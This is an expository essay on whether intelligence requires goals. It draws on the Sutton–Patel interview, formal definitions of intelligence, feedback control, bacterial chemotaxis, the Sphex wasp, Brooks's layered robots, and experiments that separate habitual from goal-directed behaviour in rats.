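# Must intelligent systems have goals? Goal-directed, habitual and reflex-like behaviour in people and machines

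## What a goal is, and why intelligence is often defined by goals

A goal, in the everyday sense, is a state of affairs that a person or animal acts to bring about. Many psychologists and computer scientists define a system's intelligence by how reliably it reaches its goals and in how wide a range of circumstances. Yet people and animals do many things competently with no evident aim. People, for example, blink at a puff of air, drive a familiar road while thinking of something else, and pick up the accent of the town they live in. Language models are neural networks that engineers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. They are a harder case, because researchers disagree about whether they have goals.

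The disagreement was clear in Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward, a number that scores its behaviour at each step. He told Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, that a system without one is "just a behaving system", and that language models have no goals. Patel answered that they do have the goal of predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Sutton said this didn't count because predicting tokens changes nothing in the world, since the tokens arrive whatever the model predicts. Patel conceded that it was not a goal about the external world.

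Sutton cares about goals because he thinks that without one there is no right or wrong thing to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets reward, so a system can check its beliefs against what happens. He also denied that language models have a world model, an internal means of predicting what follows from each possible action. He argued that they can predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen. When Patel brought up the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton conceded that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and that people in some way give it that goal.

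His point about tokens is weaker than it sounds. Less than a minute earlier he had described the next token as the model's action, the thing it should say. Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply at different times. While engineers train a model on existing text, its predictions don't change that text. In a conversation, each token the model produces becomes part of its next input, and the other person also reads it and may act on it.

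### Definitions built on achieving goals

Sutton took his definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" limits the definition to working out what to do, and excludes other things that help people achieve goals, such as strength and money. McCarthy thought that intelligence comes in kinds and degrees, in people, many animals and some machines, and he rejected the idea that "is this machine intelligent?" is a yes-or-no question.

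However, a system can be able to achieve goals without having any. A taxi driver, for example, can get to any address in the city but has no destination until a passenger names one. In the interview, Sutton went from the claim that something is intelligent if it *can* achieve goals to the claim that it must *have* them. McCarthy's sentence supports only the first claim.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, expressed the same idea mathematically. They gathered 70-odd definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) and condensed what they saw as the common core into one sentence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They also considered whether the goal could be left out, and reached a more modest conclusion than Sutton. They wrote that an agent could perhaps be intelligent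 in some abstract sense with no objective to apply its intelligence to, but that nobody could then observe the intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. This is a reason to set a goal when measuring intelligence, but it leaves open whether the system being measured must contain one.

Their formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent. Legg and Hutter require only that it have a policy, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Their version of the rule takes the whole history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. μ is one environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward in it. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces the environment, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The sum runs over E, the set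 of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward stays bounded. An agent scores high by earning a lot of reward in many environments, especially simple ones.

Legg and Hutter specify an agent's goal only through rewards because they wanted a method that would work even for agents without language. They compare this to training an animal with treats. In a narrow sense, the animal's goal is always to get more treats, but in a broad sense it is to perform whatever trick the trainer rewards.

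One of Legg and Hutter's own examples shows how little this requires of the agent. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two fair coins are tossed, and wins the coins if the guess is right. A guess of one head wins half the time, and a guess of none or of two wins a quarter of the time. Their example of a good player guesses one head every time, whatever it has seen. It earns as much reward as the game allows, though nothing in it represents coins or winning. If the coins turned out to be biased, it would still guess one head, whereas an agent that kept count of the results could adapt. So the demanding part of the definition is the requirement to do well in "a wide range of environments". Fixed policies still get a score, though a poor one. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a scale that runs from the simplest reactive agents up to an ideal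 one that does as well as any general agent could.

The same work acknowledges that the measure is purely theoretical and not suited to testing real systems directly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to give simple environments more weight.

Sutton, with Silver, Singh and colleagues, has since made a stronger claim than McCarthy's. *Reward is enough* (2021) hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities can all be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Some researchers in the field think this ties goals too closely to reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the belief that every goal amounts to maximising reward as one of the field's implicit assumptions, and argues for relaxing it.

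### Definitions that do without a given goal

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what its makers built in, how much experience it has had and how far the new tasks depart from that experience. If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed a hundred games to learn and the other a hundred million, Chollet would consider the first more intelligent, because developers can make a program skilled by giving it enough data. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow similarly called intelligence the capacity to acquire capacity, a definition that Legg and Hutter quote with some sympathy. They hold that coping with a hard problem immediately depends on experience, and that intelligence lies in adapting quickly. Their view is therefore closer to Chollet's than it looks,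 and his tasks also need a standard of success, which the tester supplies.

In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Pei Wang looks instead at how a system's behaviour relates to its experience, and especially at whether the behaviour changes as experience accumulates. This explains why a conventional program, which lacks flexibility, may not strike people as intelligent even when it beats every human at some problem.

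Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue in *Open Ended Intelligence* that giving an agent a goal means giving it a problem, and that an intelligence confined to problems someone else has posed can hardly be the most general kind. A universal goal that covered everything would not help, they say, because any action that served one part of it would damage another. They give the example of agents that meet without knowing each other's goals, and whose goals take shape only as they interact. On their view, intelligence starts with forming problems, before there is anything to solve. They use the term *open-ended intelligence* for the process by which a system comes to have a world of distinct objects, and aims within it.

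This is a fair complaint against any definition that takes the goal as given, but the alternative has serious drawbacks. Weinbaum and Veitas admit that nobody can ever speak of their concept clearly, and they offer no way to say that one system has more of it than another. The process they describe also ends with agents that have goals, though it doesn't assume that the goals were there at the start.

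### Three things that people call a goal

Much of the argument about goals arises because people use the word "goal" to mean several things. Suppose a mouse runs the same maze every day and finds cheese at the end.

A *represented goal* is an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers the system's actions towards it. The mouse may have one, such as a brain state that stands for the cheese and guides its turns. In what McCarthy calls logical AI, the represented goal is literally a sentence in a formal language, and the program infers which actions would achieve it. If the mouse has a represented goal and a world model of the maze, it can plan, which means predicting the outcomes of several actions, comparing them and choosing one. But the mouse may have no represented goal. Its policy may just be "left at the lamp, right at the scratched wall", which gets it to the cheese every day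 without representing the cheese.

A visitor watching the mouse through the glass lid will say that it is after the cheese and correctly predict where it is about to go. This is an *attributed goal*, one that an observer ascribes to a system because doing so predicts its behaviour well. If she offers the mouse a choice of foods, she can also write down a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the system prefers, such as three for cheese and one for bread. These numbers summarise the mouse's choices and may not correspond to anything in its head.

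Over the weeks, the cheese also strengthened whatever behaviour led the mouse to it. The equivalent in a machine is the *training objective*, the quantity engineers use to score a learning system's outputs during training. The trained system does not have to represent that quantity, just as a mouse that learned its turns by rote does not have to have cheese in mind.

These can differ in a single animal. If the cheese has always been in the same corner, the mouse may have learned to head for the corner. In that case, the training rewarded getting cheese and the visitor attributes a desire for cheese, but the mouse's brain represents a place. The mouse's behaviour would not reveal the difference until someone moved the cheese.

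A test that Sutton (2001) takes from William James, in the note *Mind is About Information*, helps a little. In 1890 James compared an air bubble with a frog. The bubble rises through water into an upturned jar and stays there, while the frog, caught under the same jar, keeps trying things until it finds a way round. James took the pursuit of a fixed end by varying means as the mark of a mind. An experimenter could apply this test by blocking the mouse's usual corridor. A mouse that knows only its two turns will be stuck. If the mouse promptly takes another route to the cheese, it probably represents where it is going, but this isn't certain, because a mouse that wanders until it smells food will also reach the cheese.

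### Sutton's two answers

Much of the disagreement between Patel and Sutton is about what the word "goal" means. Next-token prediction is a training objective, so it doesn't answer Sutton's request for an outcome in the world that the model acts to bring about.

Sutton's own earlier account of goals makes the denial harder to defend. In a note of July 2016, *The Definition of Intelligence*, he asked how anyone could tell whether a system really has a goal or only seems to. He concluded that having a goal is a property of the relation between a system and an observer, not of the system alone, and that a goal-achieving system is one "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms". A thermostat has the goal of keeping the house at a constant temperature for the owner, but not for the engineer who designs it or the repairman who has to know which part has failed. A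 chess program has the goal of checkmate for a weak player who knows nothing of its workings, but if it does not search very deeply, its author may understand it better by thinking about the code. Sutton's *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020) keeps the same criterion.

Sutton credits the idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking what Dennett called the intentional stance towards something means treating it as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what those beliefs and desires make sensible. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's criterion that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system. List adds that many people will object that this seems to make agency too dependent on the interpreter. The thermostat illustrates the worry, because whether it has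 a goal depends on who is observing it. List would rather ask whether there are good explanatory reasons to view the system as an agent.

Suppose a programmer gives a language model some code that fails a test and asks it to fix the code. She cannot follow what the model's billions of numerical weights are doing, but she can predict that it will keep trying fixes until the test passes. Describing the model by that outcome is far more useful to her than describing its weights, so by the 2016 criterion the model has a goal. It would be odd to say that her thermostat has a goal but the model does not.

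Sutton might answer in two ways. He might say that the best description of a language model is that it writes what a person would write at that point, which mentions neither outcomes nor mechanisms. This description is often right for a model trained only to predict text, and it fits his view of these models as mimics. The description fits much less well once engineers have trained a model to complete tasks, as his own concession about proofs also suggests. Or he might say that a goal must be something the system learns from as it goes along. He complained to Patel that nothing surprises a language model, because an unexpected event leaves it unchanged. But a thermostat never learns either, so this requirement would rule out the goal he attributed to it in 2016.

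It seems most likely that Sutton meant an attributed goal in 2016 and something more demanding in 2025, closer to a represented goal together with a reward that the system keeps learning from. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he again called having a goal a central part of intelligence, though his main complaint was that a language model's weights stay fixed while people use it. According to the programme's summary, he put such models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, well above what "just a behaving system" would suggest.

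### Acting without thinking is not acting without a goal

In everyday speech, people also often confuse acting without thinking with acting without an aim. Psychologists call behaviour *goal-directed* when it depends on what the person or animal expects the action to bring about and on what that outcome is worth at the moment. Experimenters can test this through outcome devaluation, in which they make the outcome worthless and watch whether the action stops. Behaviour is *implicit* when someone produces it without conscious deliberation, and it may or may not be goal-directed.

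Some implicit behaviour does not depend on the value of its outcome. A reflex is a response that the present stimulus fixes, regardless of that value. A habit is a learned response that a context triggers, and it continues for a time after its outcome has lost its value. Other implicit behaviour does depend on the outcome's value. For example, a person deep in conversation reaches for a glass of water without thinking, but stops once the glass is empty or they are no longer thirsty.

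The disputed case is deliberation without a goal. Someone may think hard about what she promised, and then do it because she promised, expecting no good to come of it. A critic can always reply that keeping the promise was her goal. If so, the goal is unusual because it is the action itself rather than a result of the action.

| | Goal-directed | Not goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | Comparing train times so as to reach an interview by nine | Working out what one promised, and doing it because one promised, whatever comes of it |
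| **Implicit** | Reaching for a glass of water in mid-conversation, and no longer reaching once it is empty | Pressing the light switch on entering a room during a power cut |

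## Feedback and reflexes: purposeful-looking behaviour without a represented outcome

An old household thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm up. When the room cools, the strip bends until it touches an electrical contact, which starts the furnace. When the room warms up, the strip bends back, the circuit breaks and the furnace stops. The owner sets the temperature by turning a dial, which moves the contact so that the strip has to bend more or less before touching it. Engineers call this *negative feedback*, in which a device measures how far some quantity is from a target and acts to reduce the difference.

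A thermostat looks purposeful because it can keep a house at 20°C as the weather changes, but its metal strip responds only to the strip's own temperature. If a lamp warms the strip, the furnace stays off while the bedrooms get cold. The thermostat also reacts late. The radiators keep giving out heat after the furnace stops, so the room's temperature swings a little above and below the target.

The thermostat's dial is at most a very minimal representation of a goal. Its position stands for 20°C and helps control when the furnace runs, but nothing in the thermostat represents what the furnace does. If an electrician mistakenly wired the thermostat's heating contact to an air conditioner, the thermostat would keep cooling a house that was already too cold.

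### How a bacterium finds food

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, has nothing like a thermostat's dial. It swims by rotating several whip-like filaments. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line for about a second. Biologists call this a *run*. When some of the filaments reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell *tumbles* on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then swims off in a new, nearly random direction.

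The cell can't choose its direction, but it can compare concentrations of food over time, though not between its two ends. Receptors on its surface bind an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, and this makes a tumble less likely. A slower chemical process gradually cancels the effect, so the receptors' activity depends on how the concentration in the last second or so compares with the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the cell happens to be swimming towards the aspartate, the concentration rises and the run lasts longer. Runs in other directions end sooner, so on average the cell drifts towards the source.

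In 1972 the biochemists Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated the mechanism by quickly mixing *Salmonella*, which swims in the same way, into a solution with a higher, uniform concentration of attractant. No direction led to more attractant, but for a while the cells swam without tumbling, as they would on the way to food. Such a cell tumbles less when the attractant has been increasing, but nothing in it represents a place or a concentration that it is trying to reach.

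### Purpose as feedback

An influential argument that some machines have purposes of their own grew out of research during the Second World War. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. They then wrote a short paper about purpose in general with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

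Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo, they argued, does have an intrinsic purpose. Signals from the target correct its course, and the remaining error controls it at each moment. They proposed to reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

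Rosenblueth and colleagues also held that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal at some time. A frog striking at a fly uses such a signal only before it moves, because the strike is too fast for new visual information to change it. A torpedo keeps receiving signals, which helps when the target moves, but continuous correction can go wrong. If a machine steering towards a light turns too far, it may correct too strongly, overshoot further on the other side, and swing more and more widely until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this feedback.

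Their account also ranks purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows whatever it reacts to, with no sign that it extrapolates the path of a moving source. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes more prediction, since the thrower has to foresee both paths.

This makes purpose scientifically respectable without appealing to causes that come after their effects. But Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately left the system's internal structure out of their definition. They defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", so the goal is an attributed one. They granted that this was vague. The definition is also hard to apply when the goal is not there. A man may search his house for keys that he dropped in the street. No signals from the keys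 guide him, yet he is plainly looking for them. The natural explanation is that something in his head stands for the keys.

### The marble in the bowl

The philosophers of science Richard Braithwaite, in the 1950s, and Ernest Nagel, in the 1960s and 1970s, looked for a criterion that did not depend on signals from a target. On their view, a system is directed towards an end if its behaviour is *plastic*, meaning it can reach that end from many starting points and by different routes, and *persistent*, meaning it makes up for disturbances on the way. The thermostat and the bacterium qualify, and so does the man with the lost keys, at least when he finds them.

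A marble in a bowl also ends up at the bottom wherever someone lets go of it. If they flick it on the way down, it takes another route and still reaches the bottom. Almost nobody wants to say that the marble is trying to get there.

Nagel answered this by requiring that the quantities involved be independent of one another. In a heated house, the temperature of the room and the state of the furnace can vary separately. If someone cuts the wire between the thermostat and the furnace, the room can be cold while the furnace stays off. A cold room starts the furnace only because the thermostat connects the two. The force that pulls the marble back, however, is already fixed by the slope where it sits. Nobody could remove that force without changing the marble, the bowl or gravity, so the marble has no separate mechanism that compensates for a disturbance.

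This distinction seems right, though it depends on how one divides a system into parts. An engineer would readily list the furnace and the room separately, but the division is less obvious in a bacterium, where the same molecules take part in many reactions. The repaired criterion also requires only a mechanism that compensates, which the thermostat has. So we can use the criterion to separate regulation from mere settling, but not to determine whether a system represents the end it reaches.

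### The wasp that repeated itself

Philosophers and computer scientists have often used a digger wasp called *Sphex* to show how easily behaviour can look more intelligent than it is. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow and goes inside, apparently to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the usual telling, she does this every time the cricket is moved, forty times in one case, and never pulls it straight in.

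The explanation given with the story is that the wasp follows a chain of reflexes. The cricket at the entrance triggers the visit, and finding it there when she comes out triggers the dragging. If the cricket is in the wrong place, she repeats the chain from an earlier link.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the tale to its origins and found that the evidence had always been mixed. The French naturalist Henri Fabre did the original experiment and reported the forty repetitions in 1879. But he also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the experiment in America around 1900, and their wasp gave up the extra visit after a few trials. The popular version came from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. A book in his reference list described both Fabre's result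 and the Peckhams' in the same paragraph, but Wooldridge left out the Peckhams'. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter then made his version famous.

Jane Brockmann's 1985 test is the most systematic that Keijzer describes. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as fifteen positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. The visit may also have a practical use. Walter Teschner observed in 1959 that some digger wasps use it to turn round so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. To skip the visit, they have to learn to turn at the entrance instead.

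So the popular story greatly overstates how rigid these wasps are. But the ten that broke out did not necessarily have a represented goal. A response can weaken simply because an animal has just made it several times, which would end the loop even if the wasp had no idea of a cricket in a burrow. The twelve that carried on may still have had a represented goal, since an animal can represent where it wants to end up and still be bad at finding a shortcut.

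Keijzer also reports a finding that is harder to explain with a chain of reflexes. Gerard Baerends and his wife studied a related wasp that looks after several nests at once and feeds each larva over several days. They built artificial nests from plaster so they could change the number of caterpillars inside. The wasp inspects a nest and then adjusts how much food she brings according to what she found, and the effect lasts into the next day. By then she may be hunting some way from the nest, with neither the larva nor its food in view, so something in her must carry the result of the inspection. That state represents how things were in the nest, which is more than a reflex needs. It remains unclear whether it also represents the outcome she is working towards, a well-stocked nest.

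### Brooks's layered robots

Chains and layers of simple responses like the wasp's might produce even more complex behaviour in a robot. In the mid-1980s, as Gat (1998) explains in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, most AI researchers thought that a mobile robot needed one system for sensing, another for planning and another for execution. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Rodney Brooks (1986) of MIT instead gave each layer a complete behaviour of its own, such as avoiding objects or wandering about, and connected each layer to the sensors and the motors. He called the design the *subsumption architecture* because a higher layer can take over (subsume) the role of a lower one.

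The bottom layer keeps the robot from hitting things. Twelve sonar sensors measure the distance to nearby objects. One module treats each object as if it were pushing the robot away, with a force that falls off as the square of the distance, and adds up the pushes. When the total is large enough, a second module makes the robot turn and move away. A third stops the robot if something is directly ahead.

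The next layer up makes the robot wander. One module picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and another adjusts it to avoid obstacles and sends it to the motors. Each message to the motors *suppresses* the bottom layer's command, replacing it for a fixed period. A wire can also *inhibit* a module, blocking its output without replacing it. The bottom layer keeps running throughout, so if the wandering layer stops sending messages, the bottom layer's commands get through again and the robot still avoids collisions.

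With only the bottom layer running, the robot found an open space and stayed there until something came near. Two people could herd it through doorways or between rows of disk drives. With the second layer added, it roamed a laboratory and a machine room without anyone directing it. None of this required the robot to keep a map from one moment to the next or compare possible routes.

Brooks had also partly built a third layer, which looked for a stretch of free space and steered the robot towards the far end of it. When people walked in front of the robot, it went round them and continued to the same destination. Sometimes a sonar error put the destination behind a wall. The attraction of the destination and the repulsion of the wall then nearly cancelled out, and the robot stopped. After a few idle seconds, another module started a new search for a destination.

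This third layer does contain a represented goal. It stores the destination as an angle and a distance, tracks how far the robot has moved, and sends out headings until the robot is close enough. The stored numbers represent a place the robot has yet to reach, and the layer uses them to steer it there. The module, which Brooks named Pathplan, does not plan, because it compares no alternatives. Brooks later described his position in a way that fits this module awkwardly. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him as rejecting explicit representations of goals inside the machine, while allowing partial models of the world.

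Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, argues that Brooks's robots have as much or as little representation as traditional AI, but differ from it in lacking central control. This seems right for Brooks's 1986 robot. Brooks showed that a robot could work without a central planner, which is a weaker result than showing that it could work without goals.

### Pengi

Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, tried a similar approach in 1987 on the arcade game Pengo. The player moves a penguin around a maze of ice blocks while bees hunt it, and the penguin can crush a bee by kicking a block into it. In Agre and Chapman's program, Pengi, a simulated visual system picked out a few relevant things on the screen, and a fixed network of logic gates turned what it found into the next move. A conventional planning program would instead have recorded the position of every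 block and bee and then searched through possible sequences of moves, while the bees kept moving.

All the rules in the network ran at once. One rule might call for running away from a bee that was close, while another called for kicking a block that lay in line with a bee. When these actions conflicted, further gates determined which one overrode the other. The rules referred to things by their current role, such as "the bee that is chasing me now", so a single rule covered every bee. The drawback was that Pengi had no way to register whether the bee chasing it was the same one that had chased it earlier.

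Agre and Chapman said Pengi played badly, but it could get behind a block, kick it at a bee, and run when a bee chased it. Someone watching would say it was trying to kill the bee. Agre and Chapman had that outcome in mind when they wrote the rule for kicking the block, but the rule refers only to the current state of the block and the bee.

### Kirsh's reply

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, asked how much of human life could work this way. He read Brooks as suggesting that 97% of human activity needs no concepts, and he accepted more of this claim than one might expect. A jigsaw puzzle, for instance, takes a lot of looking but very little thought. The player can see whether a piece fits, and a piece that fits never causes problems later. Kirsh called behaviour like this *situation-determined*. It works when everything relevant is visible and no move that looks good now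 leads to a dead end.

He listed five kinds of activity that do not meet these conditions:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one often has to predict
- responding to what lies beyond the reach of the senses, as when someone takes precautions against a future danger
- understanding a situation from a viewpoint other than one's own, as when someone follows a new recipe or takes advice
- solving problems, such as working out how much paper it will take to wrap a parcel
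- creative activity that no stimulus prompts, including much of our use of language

Someone making tea for guests could pour and stir just by responding to the immediate situation. But they first have to work out how many cups to put out, and the guests may be in another room.

Kirsh also thought that robots like Brooks's handled desires too simply. He called their approach the refrigerator model of desire, in which a creature opens the door, looks at what is there, and lets its strongest need decide. This works for a hungry animal in front of food, but much less well for someone who turns down a dull breakfast because she has a voucher for a five-course lunch, since the lunch is not in front of her. Kirsh argued that a creature with many desires at once has to weigh them against each other, and that to do this it needs representations of the states of the world it might bring about.

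Some items on his list are more convincing than others. Prediction alone doesn't require much conceptual ability, since a cat can head off a mouse without, as far as anyone knows, having a theory of how mice behave. Several of his arguments also rest on the difficulty of seeing how a system could do something without concepts, which may only reflect what engineers could build in 1991. He did allow that a system might have the abilities he associated with concepts without containing anything that looked like a symbol. Having a concept is also different from having a goal, since someone can know that a parcel needs two sheets of paper without wanting to wrap it.

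Kirsh's second kind of activity matters most for the question of goals. He observed that a creature driven by perception can anticipate the future only if there is evidence of that future in its present. Likewise, it can respond to the value of an outcome only if there is present evidence of that value. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food, and fails to swim towards others that it uses readily. The cell's receptor for a chemical responds in the same way whether or not the chemical is useful to the cell. *E. coli* also has a receptor that responds to the state of its own energy supply, but this too turns the relevant fact into a present stimulus.

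A thermostat will keep heating a house after the family has left for a fortnight, even though the warmth benefits no one. Engineers can fix this by adding a motion sensor that signals when the house is empty. But someone has to anticipate each such case and install a sensor for it.

Suppose a woman eats fish in the canteen on Monday and is ill at home that night. On Tuesday the canteen looks and smells the same, and she has never felt ill there. If the sight of the door triggered a reflex to walk in, she would walk in. To stay away, she has to connect the door with the fish and the fish with her illness, and nothing she sees or smells on Tuesday links them.

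## Habits and planning: two ways to choose the same action

Psychologists have put rats in a position similar to that of the woman at the canteen door. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Later, in its home cage, it eats some of the same pellets, and the experimenter injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. The rat then goes back to the lever, where it has never felt sick. Like her, it can hold back only by combining what it learned in two places.

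Two older theories of learning predict different behaviour from the rat. Edward Thorndike, who studied animal learning around 1900, thought that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response, without becoming part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman, a generation later, thought that animals learn what their actions lead to. As Drummond and Niv (2020) explain, if Tolman was right, the rat should press less if it no longer wants the food or if pressing no longer produces it. If Thorndike was right, the rat should keep pressing in both cases.

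### Making the outcome worthless

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson turned this disagreement into the standard test, outcome devaluation, in the early 1980s. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes its stages. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food worthless to the rat by pairing it with nausea or letting the rat eat its fill. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, but pressing it now produces nothing.

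Experimenters leave the food out of the last stage because, if pressing still delivered nauseating pellets, even a purely habitual rat would soon press less, as though it had foreseen the result. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats whose pressing was unaffected by the devaluation while the lever produced nothing, but fell once it delivered the nauseating food again. These rats also visited the food tray less during the test without food, so they were not indifferent to the food's new value.

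With enough training, a goal-directed action can become a habit. In Adams's 1982 experiment, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed much less after he devalued the food, so their pressing met the test for goal-directed behaviour. Rats that had made 500 rewarded presses pressed about as much as rats whose food he had not devalued, so their pressing had become a habit.

Later experiments complicated this picture. Rats that can press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* reports that long training made lever pressing in mice insensitive to devaluation, but the same animals still licked less and checked the food tray less when the food was devalued. The cue also matters. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the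 lever slid into the box at the start of every trial, and the rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but soon lost that sensitivity.

Training can even make rats more sensitive to devaluation at first. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of ten or eleven rats for 2, 8 or 16 days. Only the 8-day group was sensitive to devaluation. The rats trained for 2 days can hardly have had well-practised habits, so it's risky to infer a habit from a single failed devaluation test.

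### Breaking the link between action and outcome

In the *contingency degradation* test, the food keeps its value but pressing stops making any difference to whether the rat gets it. As Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, describes it, the experimenter raises the probability of getting a particular outcome without the action. One can write the link between pressing and food as

$$\Delta P = P(\text{food} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{food} \mid \text{no press})$$

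Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses the lever, and no chance when it doesn't. ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, is then 0.05. If the experimenter also delivers a pellet with a 5% chance in each second when the rat does not press, ΔP falls to zero and the rat loses no pellets by stopping.

In this test, Dickinson and Balleine found that rats choosing between a lever and a chain do less of the action whose food now comes even when they don't perform it. Thorndike's theory has difficulty explaining this, because food still follows the action as often as before and should keep strengthening it. Using two actions helps rule out the possibility that the rats were merely full or distracted, since they should then do less of both. When the action is a habit, however, rats tend to keep doing it.

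Some experimenters withhold food whenever the rat presses, but this is a less useful test for habits. A rat that is pursuing food may still press for a while, because it learned over hundreds of earlier trials that pressing works.

### Stored values and planning

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan explained the devaluation results with ideas from reinforcement learning. They proposed that the brain has two ways of estimating the reward an action will eventually bring. It can store a single number for each action in each situation and adjust it with experience, or it can use a world model to work out what each action will lead to and what that outcome is worth now. Researchers call the first method *model-free* and the second *model-based*.

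Suppose a rat has a stored value of 10 for pressing a lever and 6 for pulling a chain, and always takes the action with the higher value. While the rat is in its home cage, the experimenter makes the lever's food worthless to it. A rat that plans will switch to the chain on the first trial, because it predicts that the lever leads to food now worth 0 and the chain to food worth 6.

A rat that relies on stored values still has 10 for the lever. That number changes only when the rat presses and something comes of it, according to the rule

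$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

Here Q is the stored value, r is the reward the rat just received, and α is the *learning rate*, which determines how far one experience moves the value. The difference in brackets is the *prediction error*. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 0, each press removes a tenth of the current value. The value falls from 10 to 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and, on the fifth press, about 5.9, which is below the chain's 6. With a learning rate of 0.01, the rat would need 51 presses. If the food made the rat ill, so that r was −10, three presses would be enough at a learning rate of 0.1.

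Real animals do not always take the action with the higher value, so the switch would be less sudden. The rule also needs another term when reward comes only after several actions. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* gives this version, in which the prediction error also includes the stored value of the next action. A rat can then learn that pressing is good because it leads to the food tray, which already has a high value.

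The stored 10 summarises how much good has come of pressing the lever, but not whether that good was food, water or a way out of the box, so it is not a represented goal. A planning rat does have a represented goal, because its world model includes the food and the food's present value guides its choice. On an ordinary day, however, both rats press the lever and eat, and an observer would attribute the same goal to each.

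Kool (2018) notes that a planner can change course without relearning its model, but needs more time and computation than a system that looks up stored values. Daw and colleagues used this trade-off to explain why training matters. In their model, each system estimates how uncertain it is about an action's value, and the less uncertain system controls behaviour.

Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain than the stored values. Once the planner has the information that the tray contains food, it can immediately work out the value of every action that leads to the tray. Stored values take longer to update because the information has to pass back from each action to the one before it. After long training, both systems have plenty of experience, but each step of planning still adds some error. The lever is one step further from the food than the tray is, so the planner's estimate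 for the lever remains less certain, and stored values come to control lever pressing.

The model also reproduces the exceptions. Going to the tray takes only one step of planning, so it stays goal-directed. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, so the planner stays in control. Studies of rats with brain damage support the idea that the two systems can work separately. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, remain sensitive to devaluation despite long training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it.

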